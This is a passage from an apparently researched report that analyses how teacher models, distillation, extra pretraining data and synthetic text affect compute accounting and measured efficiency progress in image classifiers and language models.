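Training on a much larger dataset doesn't have to take much more compute. The ImageNet-only ViT-B went through 1.28 million images 300 times, or 384 million images in all. One pass through JFT-300M covers 78% as many, so the compute depends mostly on how many passes the developer makes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet is usually a small part of the total. *DINOv2* (2023) reports about 22,000 GPU-hours of pretraining and 1,000 of fine-tuning on ImageNet for a Meta model. A strict final-run count would include only the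 1,000.

The gain of more than six points overstates what the extra images did, because the ImageNet-only version had a poor training recipe. Touvron, Cord and colleagues at Facebook trained the same network on ImageNet alone in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), using heavier data augmentation (randomly cropping, recolouring and blending the images). Their DeiT-B reached 83.1% at the same image size, only a point below the version pretrained on JFT-300M. The better recipe would probably have helped the pretrained network too, so one point is likely an underestimate of the extra images' effect. Large networks seem to need the extra images more. ViT-L, with 307 million parameters, reached 76.5% when trained on ImageNet alone, which was worse than ViT-B, while an even larger ViT pretrained on JFT-300M reached 88.55%.

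### A teacher that labels new photographs

Developers who have many unlabeled photographs can use a model to label them. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained an EfficientNet "teacher" on ImageNet and used it to label 300 million other images. They then trained a larger EfficientNet "student" on both sets, made the student the new teacher, and repeated the process. They added noise while the student trained, for example by distorting its images, to make its task harder than the teacher's.

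The final student reached 88.4%, while EfficientNet-B7, one of the larger versions trained on ImageNet alone, reached 84.3%. The new images explain only part of the four-point gap, because the student was also a bigger network and other developers had raised an ImageNet-only EfficientNet to 85.7% with different training methods. Still, the result was two points better than the previous record, which used 3.5 billion Instagram images with rough labels.

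Generating the labels took little compute, because the teacher labelled each photograph only once, and running a network on a photograph takes a third as much compute as training on it. If teacher and student are the same size and the student goes through the photographs ten times, labelling adds about 3% to the compute used to train the student. The share is smaller if the student is larger.

Training the earlier teachers took much more compute. Unlike earlier generations of language models, the earlier rounds of a project such as Noisy Student don't take much less compute than the later ones, because every round after the first trains on the same 300 million images with a network that may be as large as the next round's. If three rounds are equal in size, together they take three times as much compute as the final run. Counting only the final run and the last teacher would then miss a third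 of the total.

### The bill for DeiT's teacher

Touvron and colleagues also trained DeiT-B with a teacher but no extra images. The teacher was RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network with 84 million parameters. Convolutional networks are the older kind of image classifier, which compares neighbouring pixels. They had trained the teacher on the same ImageNet images as the student, and it scored 82.9% by itself.

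Without a teacher, DeiT-B reached 81.8% accuracy on images 224 pixels wide. Training it to match the teacher's output probabilities left accuracy at 81.8%, but using only the teacher's top guess as a label raised it to 83.0%. The best version added an input token trained to predict the teacher's guess, while the usual token predicted the true label. Averaging the two predictions gave 83.4%.

The compute for this 1.6-point gain can be calculated from published operation counts. DeiT-B needs 17.5 billion operations to process one image, and the teacher needs about 16 billion, as its name indicates. Training on an image takes three times as many operations as processing it, and the student went through 384 million images. The teacher also had to process every one of them, because the random changes made to an image can change the teacher's prediction. The table assumes that the teacher's own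 training was equally long.

| Item | Billion operations per image | Total operations | Share of the student's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 52.5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 100% |
| Running the teacher | 16 | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 30% |
| Training the teacher | 48 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 91% |
| Total | | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 222% |

(These operation counts appear to treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so the totals in FLOP are about twice as high. The shares don't change.)

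The teacher's share is larger when measured by time. Touvron and colleagues needed 53 hours to train DeiT-B on a machine with eight GPUs, and report that a similar run for the teacher was 20% slower. That would put the teacher's training time at 120% of the student's, and the total at about 2.5 times the student's.

Whether the 1.6-point gain is worth the extra compute depends on the alternatives. Training DeiT-B for longer wouldn't have helped much, because its accuracy without a teacher levelled off after about 400 passes. Fine-tuning it without a teacher for 25 more passes on larger images, 384 pixels wide, raised its accuracy to 83.1%. That adds about 26% to the training compute, slightly less than running the teacher does. But the network then needs three times as much compute to classify each image, whereas a distilled DeiT-B needs almost exactly as much as an ordinary one.

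A more accurate teacher didn't always produce a more accurate student. When Touvron and colleagues used a DeiT-B as the teacher, the new DeiT-B gained only 0.1 points. A much smaller convolutional teacher, RegNetY-4GF, scored 80.0%, below a DeiT-B trained without a teacher, but its student reached 82.7%. A teacher four times its size produced a student with 83.1%. The researchers suspect that the student inherits the convolutional network's bias toward local patterns. If so, the student's gain depends more on how the teacher's design differs from its own than on how much compute went into the teacher. By the same arithmetic as in the table, training and running the small teacher would add about 30% to the compute of the student's run, for roughly two thirds of the gain from the larger teacher.

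### Labels made once and stored

Much of the compute for DeiT's teacher came from running it again at every pass. *All Tokens Matter* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2021) instead ran a teacher once over each ImageNet image and stored the results. The teacher labelled each region of an image separately, so the program could crop the stored labels to match whenever a training step cropped the image. Keeping only the top five guesses for each region cut the storage from 2 terabytes to 10 gigabytes. The method is called token labelling because each patch of the image gets its own label.

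The student model LV-ViT-S, with 26 million parameters, reached 82.5% accuracy with ImageNet's own labels and 83.3% when labels from a teacher were added. The teacher was NFNet-F6, a large convolutional network that scored 86.3%. Jiang and colleagues describe the extra computation during training as negligible and list all their results as using no external data.

The first claim holds for running the teacher, but probably not for training it. The student, LV-ViT-S, takes 6.6 billion operations per image, so 300 passes of training take about 5,900 billion operations for each ImageNet image. Published tables give 290 billion for NFNet-F5, the next smaller network in the same family as the teacher, NFNet-F6, on images slightly smaller than the ones NFNet-F6 labelled. A single labelling pass therefore adds a little over 5% to the compute of the student's training run. If NFNet-F5 trained for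 as many passes as the student, on the smaller images its developers used for training, its run would take more than 25 times as much compute as the student's, and NFNet-F6 would take even more.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on seven vision transformers and four networks of other designs. If all eleven used the same stored labels, each one's share of the teacher's training compute would still be more than twice what LV-ViT-S used in its own run. That is a lot of upstream compute for a gain of 0.8 points, although a developer who already has the teacher avoids almost all of it.

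### One large teacher and nine students

By 2025 some developers were training very large teachers mainly to produce smaller models. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters on unlabelled images. Most of these images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram posts, from which they selected 1.7 billion using the older DINOv2 model. To test the network on ImageNet, they froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top. They then distilled it into nine smaller networks with between 21 million and 840 million parameters.

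The larger students nearly matched the teacher on ordinary photographs, but the students fell further behind on a harder test. On a relabelled version of the ImageNet test set, the teacher scored 90.4%, the student with 300 million parameters (ViT-L) 90.2%, and the smallest transformer (ViT-S) 87.0%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, they scored 79.0%, 74.8% and 50.9%, respectively.

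The choice of test also affects whether the teacher seems to have helped. ConvNeXt-Large, the biggest convolutional student, scored 88.9% on the relabelled ImageNet test. The same network scored slightly higher, 89.6%, when trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with human-made labels. On ObjectNet the student scored higher, at 59.3% against 55.0%. A study that set its target score on ImageNet would find no saving from the teacher in this case.

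Pretraining the teacher took 61,440 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 6,800 for each of the nine students if split evenly. Siméoni and colleagues don't give the hours for distillation in their account of its compute, but their operation counts allow an estimate. During pretraining, the network processed ten crops of each image, two large and eight small. With this method, a slowly changing copy of the network normally also processes the two large crops to provide the training targets. In distillation, the finished teacher provides the targets for all the students at once, so each extra student adds only the compute for its own training.

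The table assumes that distillation used as many images per step as pretraining, that all nine students shared one run of the teacher, and that the chips were equally efficient throughout. Distillation ran for 1.25 million steps and pretraining for 1 million.

| Student | Own training (H100-hours) | Plus one ninth of the teacher | Plus the whole teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 21 million parameters | 200 | 8,400 | 74,000 |
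| ViT-L, 300 million parameters | 3,000 | 11,100 | 77,000 |
| ViT-H+, 840 million parameters | 8,200 | 16,400 | 82,000 |

The teacher's compute here includes both its pretraining and the roughly 12,000 hours needed to run it during distillation. Splitting that compute evenly among the students gives ViT-S about half the total of ViT-H+, although ViT-S's own training took less than a thirtieth as much. Splitting it in proportion to the students' sizes would be just as defensible and would give ViT-S a far smaller total.

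The totals are also too low because they leave out the later stages of the teacher's training and the compute used to choose the images. The whole project took about 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as the pretraining run. Divided among the students, that would be a million GPU-hours each.

Even one ninth of the teacher's pretraining energy is large compared with the energy needed to train a ViT-L directly. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports that training a ViT-L without labels or a larger teacher took about 2.7 megawatt-hours of electricity. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the DINOv3 teacher took 47 megawatt-hours, or 5.2 for each of nine students. At least 18 students would have to share the teacher before its pretraining added less energy per student than the direct run used, though this comparison ignores the quality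 of the resulting models.

Probably far more than 18 models benefit, because Meta released the DINOv3 models for others to use. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapted one of them to recognise British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras, using 0.39 kilowatt-hours per training run. The paper excludes pretraining because DINOv3's developers bore the cost. Including the energy used to train the original teacher would multiply that figure by about 120,000.

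Some student models have also become teachers. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) fine-tuned the DINOv3 ViT-L to teach small networks to identify birds of prey, and compared it with a DINOv2 teacher of the same size. Over five repetitions, the small networks' average recall (the share of each species' images they identified correctly) was 95.3% with the DINOv3 teacher and 95.1% with the DINOv2 teacher, a difference within the noise. Pretraining DINOv3's largest model took nearly five times as much energy as pretraining DINOv2's, so counting all of that energy would make the classifiers taught by DINOv3 look much less efficient than those taught by DINOv2, even though they work about equally well.

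### Which comparisons a ban on extra images distorts

A rule that allows only ImageNet data but doesn't mention teachers, like the one for OpenAI's record list, would exclude Noisy Student, the DINOv3 models and ViT-B pretrained on JFT-300M. It would admit LV-ViT-S and the distilled DeiT-B.

| Model | Help | Accuracy without and with help | Admitted? | Upstream compute, as a multiple of the final run |
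|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (2019) | Machine labels for 300 million new images | 84.3% → 88.4% (larger network) | No | Not reported |
| ViT-B (2020) | Pretraining on 300 million images | 77.9% → 84.15% | No | Not reported |
| DeiT-B (2020) | Teacher trained on ImageNet | 81.8% → 83.4% | Yes | 1.2× |
| LV-ViT-S (2021) | Stored labels from a teacher trained on ImageNet | 82.5% → 83.3% | Yes | More than 25× |

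Leaving out the teacher's compute is most misleading when a student beats an older network that had no teacher. DeiT-B scored 81.8% without a teacher, and the smaller DeiT-S reached 82.6% after 1,000 passes with one. Training DeiT-S took 12% less compute than training DeiT-B, so a list of efficiency records that counted only the final run would show a small gain. But the teacher processed every image in all 1,000 passes, which took more compute than training the student. Including that, DeiT-S used 1.9 times as much compute as DeiT-B, or 2.8 times if the teacher's own training is also counted.

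A student can also benefit from outside images through its teacher without breaking the ban. When Jiang and colleagues replaced NFNet-F6 with a teacher pretrained on JFT-300M, LV-ViT-S's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 83.5%, although the student itself still trained only on ImageNet. They left this result out of their main comparisons to be fair to models without extra data, but the ban as written would not have required that. The gain was only 0.2 points, but such a rule would also let a developer relabel ImageNet with DINOv3, whose pretraining used 1.7 billion Instagram images.

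Counting teacher compute doesn't change comparisons among networks trained without teachers, including the 44-fold reduction in training compute that Hernandez and Brown measured from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Two students with the same teacher are also comparable if they train for equally long. Touvron and colleagues tried three ways of distilling into DeiT-B, using the same teacher and nearly the same compute, so the rise in accuracy from 81.8% with the first to 83.4% with the last came from a better distillation method.

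## What teachers, checkpoints and synthetic data cost and save in language models

Developers of large language models rarely publish results both with and without a teacher, though developers of image classifiers did, and the available results are mixed. Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's models did better when a teacher's probabilities guided their pretraining, but another team found that the same approach produced weaker models than ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained hundreds of smaller models both ways to find out when a teacher's benefit justifies its compute.

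### Predicting a student's score

The teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the actual next token, and were trained on text that the teacher hadn't seen. Any difference in performance between a student and an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same amount of text was therefore due to the teacher.

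The score was the loss on new text, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues fitted this formula to 73 runs, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.22 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

For distillation, they fitted a longer one to 697 runs:

student's loss = T + T^−2.55 × [1 + (T / 1.315S)^11.1]^−47 × (2,243 / N^0.321 + 24,181 / D^0.637)^0.764

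*T* is the teacher's loss, and *S* is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same *D* tokens. Everything after the first *T* is the copying term, which measures how badly the student copies its teacher. Both formulas came within about 1% of the measured losses. The copying term is always positive, so the second formula can't describe the larger students that beat their teachers.

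The teacher's loss is the only property of the teacher in the formula. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on made no difference beyond their effect on that loss. The formula therefore gives the same result for two teachers with the same loss, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, because a student has trouble imitating a teacher that is far more capable. This effect is known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced it in a simple mathematical model, where a stronger teacher uses part of its capacity on patterns the student can't learn, at the expense of patterns the student can.

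The table applies the two formulas to a student with 500 million parameters that trains on 25 billion tokens. The middle column gives the minimum compute needed to train a teacher to each loss, counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Teacher's loss | Compute to train the teacher (FLOP) | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | None | 2.44 |
| 2.3 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 2.36 |
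| 1.9 | 3.2 × 10²² | 2.35 |
| 1.7 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.36 |

The last teacher took about 600 times as much compute as the one with a loss of 2.1 but did not improve the student. That teacher is stronger than any in the experiments, so the last row is an extrapolation. Even the step from 2.1 to 1.9, which took 15 times as much compute, improved the student by less than the formula's error. A rule that counts all of a teacher's compute toward its student would rate these nearly identical students as very different in efficiency.

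### When distillation takes less compute

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute under several counting rules. If the teacher already exists, so that only running it counts, or if many students share it, distillation does better up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. If the developer must train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training does better.

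Distillation loses its advantage because a model's size limits how good it can get. A model with 500 million parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.20 by ordinary training, however much text it is trained on. A teacher helps the student approach that limit sooner but doesn't lower it. Very close to the limit, distillation took more compute than ordinary training, even without counting the teacher's compute. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that developers could start with distillation and switch to ordinary training later, though they didn't test this.

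The paper estimates that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes roughly three quarters of the compute that ordinary training needs. For a student with 10 billion parameters and a target loss of 2.2, the figure is about half. The paper labels both figures as including the teacher's training, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it concludes just before this that ordinary training always takes less compute when the teacher's training is counted.

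In the smaller case, by the formulas, the model needs about 39 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.4 with ordinary training, and about 25 billion if it learns from a teacher with a loss of 2.3. Many kinds of teacher could reach 2.3. The table compares the one that takes the least compute to train, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is trained on 27 billion tokens, with a teacher the size of the student that is trained on 210 billion tokens.

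| Compute (10²⁰ FLOP) | Ordinary training | Teacher with 1.5 billion parameters | Teacher with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Running the teacher | None | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Training the teacher | None | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| **Total without the teacher's training** | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | 1.2 | 3.9 | 7.4 |

(These totals use the rounded coefficients and the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which Busbridge and colleagues consider too crude for small models, so they are approximate.)

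If only the student's own training is counted, distillation with either teacher takes less compute than ordinary training. Adding the compute for running the teacher eliminates the saving with the larger teacher and reduces it to about 14% with the smaller one. When the teacher's training is also included, distillation takes three to six times as much compute as ordinary training. If several students of this size train on the same stored outputs, eight students are enough to bring the compute per student below that of ordinary training with the larger teacher, and 16 are needed with the smaller one.

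The best teacher therefore depends on which compute is counted. When only running the teacher counts, Busbridge and colleagues recommend a small teacher trained on far more text than usual for its size, because every parameter adds to the compute needed to label the student's text. When the teacher's training counts and its outputs are stored, they recommend the usual balance of size and text. A student trained under the first recommendation will look very efficient if the teacher's training is left out, but its total compute will be unusually large if that training is included.

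The size of the saving also depends on how far the developer trains the small model. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, a common recipe for models that must run with little compute uses about 2,000 training tokens per parameter. A model with 500 million parameters would then train on a trillion tokens and, by Busbridge and colleagues' formula, reach a loss of about 2.25 without a teacher. A teacher could lower that loss by only 0.05. A saving measured at a loss of 2.4 would therefore be a poor guide to the saving for such a model.

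These results cover students trained to imitate a teacher's probabilities. Training on text that a teacher has written is more common today, and Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to carry over to it but didn't check. They also trained on general web text, and most of their models did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The study shows how much compute a teacher saves in predicting text, but it provides little evidence about reasoning, where DeepSeek's students gained the most.

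### When there is no more text

Busbridge and colleagues let ordinary training use as much text as its compute allowed, with little repetition. If text runs short, a developer with spare compute can only repeat the same text or train a larger model on it, and both eventually make the model worse. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, studied this situation by allowing unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They expect text to run short because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

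With standard settings, the models that Kim and colleagues trained began to memorise the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Part of the remedy was to raise weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this stronger penalty, larger models kept improving. Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged the predictions of this group, called an ensemble. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the best score the researchers expected from a single model of any size.

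They measured the gains in data, as the amount of text the standard recipe would need to match each result. The compute figures in the table are estimates based on the number of parameters and passes through the text, assuming that the ensemble's members made twice as many passes as a single model, as in Kim and colleagues' combined recipe.

| Recipe, trained on 200 million tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Text the standard recipe would need |
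|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, one model with 600 million parameters | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger penalty, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 420 million tokens |
| Stronger penalty, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 750 million tokens |

The ensemble gets 3.75 times as much out of the text but uses nearly 50 times as much compute. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. If the extra text existed, a model with 600 million parameters could make four passes through 750 million tokens with about a twelfth of the ensemble's compute. The ensemble is therefore much better when text is scarce, but worse when compute is scarce.

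Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of eight small models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 3.32 |
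| One model with 300 million parameters, trained on the ensemble's text | 3.36 |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of the size. Counting only its final run would leave out all eight teachers, which together took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if each made 16 passes through the text, as the best single model did. A single teacher also helped. A student with 300 million parameters, trained on text written by a model of the same size, reached a loss of about 3.43, well below that of the best ordinary model that size. Kim and colleagues point to a theoretical explanation that the student in effect combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start.

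This seems to contradict Busbridge and colleagues, who found that training a teacher for one student is never worth the compute. The results differ because of what else the compute could be used for. In their experiments, the compute spent on a teacher could instead have trained the student on more text, most of it fresh, which would have helped more. In Kim and colleagues' experiments there was no fresh text, and more passes through the old text made the model worse. DeiT's experiments on ImageNet were similar, because longer training on the same photographs had stopped helping.

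Kim and colleagues' student models used no outside data. Every teacher learned from the same 200 million tokens, so the students would qualify under BabyLM's original closed-system rule. The students benefited only from upstream compute, and because the developer deliberately used it for them, there is a good case for counting all of it toward their training compute.

### The bill for machine-written text

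Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, also kept outside teachers out, but tried to hold compute constant as well. They worked at a much larger scale, with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. Their method has three steps:

- Search the training text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
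- Take a model that has already gone through ordinary pretraining, and fine-tune it to write the second document of a pair when it sees the first.
- Run this model over the training text to write billions of tokens of new documents, then train a fresh model on the real and the new text together.

The model writes new documents rather than paraphrasing the originals. It used a forum post asking for good coffee houses in San Diego to write an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. Yang and colleagues think the model learns to pick out the idea two documents share, which ordinary training on one document at a time would miss.

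Each experiment compared three models trained on the same total number of tokens. One trained on about 20 passes over the real text, one had the synthetic text in place of some of that repetition, and one had far more real text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests, with the gains in percentage points.

| Model and total training tokens | Real text | Synthetic text | Accuracy with rereading | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text |
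|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.3% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The synthetic text produced between 42% and 58% of the gain that more real text would have. Yang and colleagues describe the comparison model as having 20 times as much unique text, but for the two larger experiments they had only 482 billion tokens of it, a little under ten times as much. They argue that this hardly matters, because in a smaller experiment a model that read 200 billion tokens twice did about as well as one that read 400 billion once. Results on individual tests are noisier than the averages, and on one test the larger model gained 0.8 points from synthetic text and only 0.2 from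 extra real text.

Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens that each final model trained on and call the comparison "compute-matched". The match excludes the compute used to pretrain and fine-tune the model that wrote the synthetic text, and the compute used to generate that text.

Writing the synthetic text is the smallest problem. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The 75 billion tokens in the first and smallest experiment would have added about 12% to the compute of the final run, and the synthetic text in the two larger experiments about 4% and 8%. These estimates are low because the model also has to read a source document before it writes a new one. Yang and colleagues report that ordinary pretraining took 11,000 hours on Google's TPU chips in the smallest experiment and 265,000 in the largest. If the chips wrote text as efficiently as they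 trained, writing the synthetic text would have added roughly 1,400 and 22,000 hours, respectively.

The pretrained checkpoint could add far more compute. If the model that writes the synthetic documents started as a model of the same size that had used the full token budget, pretraining it would have taken as much compute as the final run, and the true total would be more than twice the matched figure. The developer can't save much by starting from a worse checkpoint, because the quality of the text depends on the checkpoint. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

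Counting this compute probably wouldn't make rereading look better. With the doubled budget, the first model would read the same text 40 times, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of repetition fell rapidly at about that point. But Kim and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters improved models that reread their text, even without synthetic data, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed part of the gap.

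The result is good evidence about data, but it doesn't show a saving in compute. If the checkpoint used the full budget, listing the model among efficiency records at its final-run figure would leave out at least half of the compute. Yang and colleagues also used one outside model, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, to judge which documents were related, though they say the model they were training could in principle do this itself.

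Yang and colleagues cite results in which text from a stronger outside teacher was up to seven times as effective as real text, until the student neared the teacher's level. Their own method uses no stronger teacher and so avoids that limit, which would make it more interesting for frontier progress if it keeps working at larger scales. They have tested it on only three combinations of model size and data.

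### Teachers after pretraining

Most of the public argument about distillation concerns developers who use another company's model in post-training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that distillation now adds less to post-training than it used to. He was responding to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important.

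In Lambert's account, a teacher is mainly used earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when the developer trains the base model on finished answers that include the teacher's reasoning. This gets the model to reason in the first place. It also explains why some Chinese models produce text identifying themselves as Claude, since a model trained to predict Claude's text picks up its habits. Lambert thinks a teacher is most useful when a lab enters a field where others are far ahead, citing CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs lead.

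Lambert estimates that these collections contain around a million prompts, not many more than DeepSeek used for its small models. Generating answers of similar length would again take only a tiny fraction of the teacher's training compute. Lambert says that finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers, and a FLOP count doesn't include that work.

Post-training starts with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The developer then generates and filters more data and trains the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that a smaller share of the final performance now comes from the teacher because labs have scaled up reinforcement learning. Before they did, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers accounted for far more of the improvement over the base model.

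Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning itself, because it would cost too much and using one model to grade another's attempts gives unreliable results. Lambert doesn't dispute Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and others used its models in a way that resembled reinforcement learning, but thinks the number of samples was too small to have had much effect.

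Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams, which publish their training recipes in full, had trouble updating those recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller model often taught better. This fits the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured, although the cause may be different, since Lambert is describing how well a teacher's answers suit the rest of the recipe. If the pattern holds generally, a student's gain is a poor guide to how much compute its teacher took. Restricting access to the best commercial models would also be less likely to slow followers down, because a freely available model might teach them just as well.

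Lambert bases the claim that distillation adds less on knowledge of how labs work and gives no measurements. Nobody outside a lab can check what share of a model's performance came from a teacher's answers, and a lab that wanted to play down its use of a competitor's model would say much the same thing. The claim is more convincing about the newest large open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, than about small ones such as DeepSeek's students, which made large gains from fine-tuning on R1's answers.

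But Lambert also observes that labs increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and one or more teacher models correct it as it goes. If a lab trains those teachers itself, it depends less on other companies' models, but each new model may require more teacher compute. Counting only the final training run would miss that compute, as would counting only what the developer bought from outside.

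## How far the counting rule changes measured rates of progress

Nobody outside a lab can see how much a teacher contributed, so it is easier to test the counting rule by sorting models into groups than by adding up their upstream compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this approach and reports that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year when distilled models are excluded and about 5× a year when they are included. The two rates are close, but the comparison is a weaker test of the counting rule than it seems.

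### The same method with and without students

The team first put all models on one scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the team assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit is about the distance between them.

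A second equation relates capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

At the team's average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, a little over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The remainder, b, is the capability not attributed to compute, including gains from better algorithms, better data and any help from a teacher model.

The team estimated k from model families, calculated b for every model, and drew a line through the models that were the most capable when they came out. The line rises 0.297 units a year, which gives the 6×. The table shows how much the result depends on the family used to estimate k, with 95% intervals in brackets.

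| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall without distilled models | Yearly fall with distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 5× (3–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 3× (2–7×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 20× (8–40×) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | Not used | 8× (4–20×) |
| Average k | 0.168 without, 0.1625 with | 6× | 5× |

The difference between 6× and 5× is very small compared with these intervals. With distilled models included, b rose by 0.3 units a year with an interval of 0.0 to 0.5, which corresponds to between no progress and 22× a year. The rounded figures of 0.3 and 0.1625 give 6.3×, so rounding alone could account for the gap.

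Other choices made a much larger difference. When the team estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from model families, the rate at the capability frontier dropped to 2.7× a year. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×.

The team also tried a direct method close to Scher's, using capability bands 0.3 units wide instead of score levels. Ten bands had enough models, and their rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Neighbouring bands sometimes gave very different rates, such as 300× for capabilities from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10× for 1.4 to 1.7. The team considers this method quite unreliable.

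### Why the agreement doesn't settle the matter

The team kept or dropped distilled models, but it never added a teacher's compute to a student's. For each student it kept, it counted only the compute of the final training run. The comparison therefore shows whether a from-scratch rule and a final-run rule give similar rates, but not how counting teacher compute would change them.

The headline rate also follows the most capable models at each point in time. The team expects that many of the distilled models in its data are smaller, weaker versions of frontier models, and cheaper to serve. Such a model never sets a capability record, so adding or removing it can hardly change the line. It can affect only k, which barely changed.

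A second version of the analysis is a better test because it follows the models with the highest b, the ones that got the most capability out of their compute, where a small student with a strong teacher should stand out. Including distilled models still hardly changed the rates, which went from 8× to 9× with k from Llama and stayed at 4× with k from Llama 2 and 30× with k from Llama 3.1. This is decent evidence that sorting models into distilled and undistilled makes little difference, but it isn't conclusive. Students that appear early as well as late don't steepen the line, and some of the supposedly undistilled models may have had teachers too.

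Counting teacher compute could change the rate much more. Multiplying a model's compute by a factor *m* lowers its b by k × ln *m*. If a teacher took ten times as much compute as the student's own run, *m* is 11 and the student's b falls by 0.40, which is more than a year of progress on this measure. If a line from a model without a teacher to that student spans two and a half years, counting the teacher would lower its rate from 6× a year to a little over 2×.

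### One score level, recounted

Scher's line for index scores of 25 and above, which falls 210× a year, is a good test case because it depends heavily on one odd model. The line starts in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and ends just under a year later. The rate fell to about 50× a year when Scher removed the most influential model, which wasn't Llama. Shah pointed to EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, as a key point on the line and couldn't explain it.

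LG AI Research, the AI lab of the South Korean company LG, describes the model in *EXAONE 4.0* (2025). Training the model on 12 trillion tokens took 8.65 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens took 2.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both FLOP figures equal 6 × parameters × tokens, so they cover only pretraining.

LG doesn't say that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. It describes a big expansion of the fine-tuning data, with several answers to each mathematics and coding problem, but doesn't name the model that generated them. It also says that training on world knowledge should allow "the distillation of extensive knowledge". During reinforcement learning, LG trained the model on its own answers and used a language model to grade some of the science answers.

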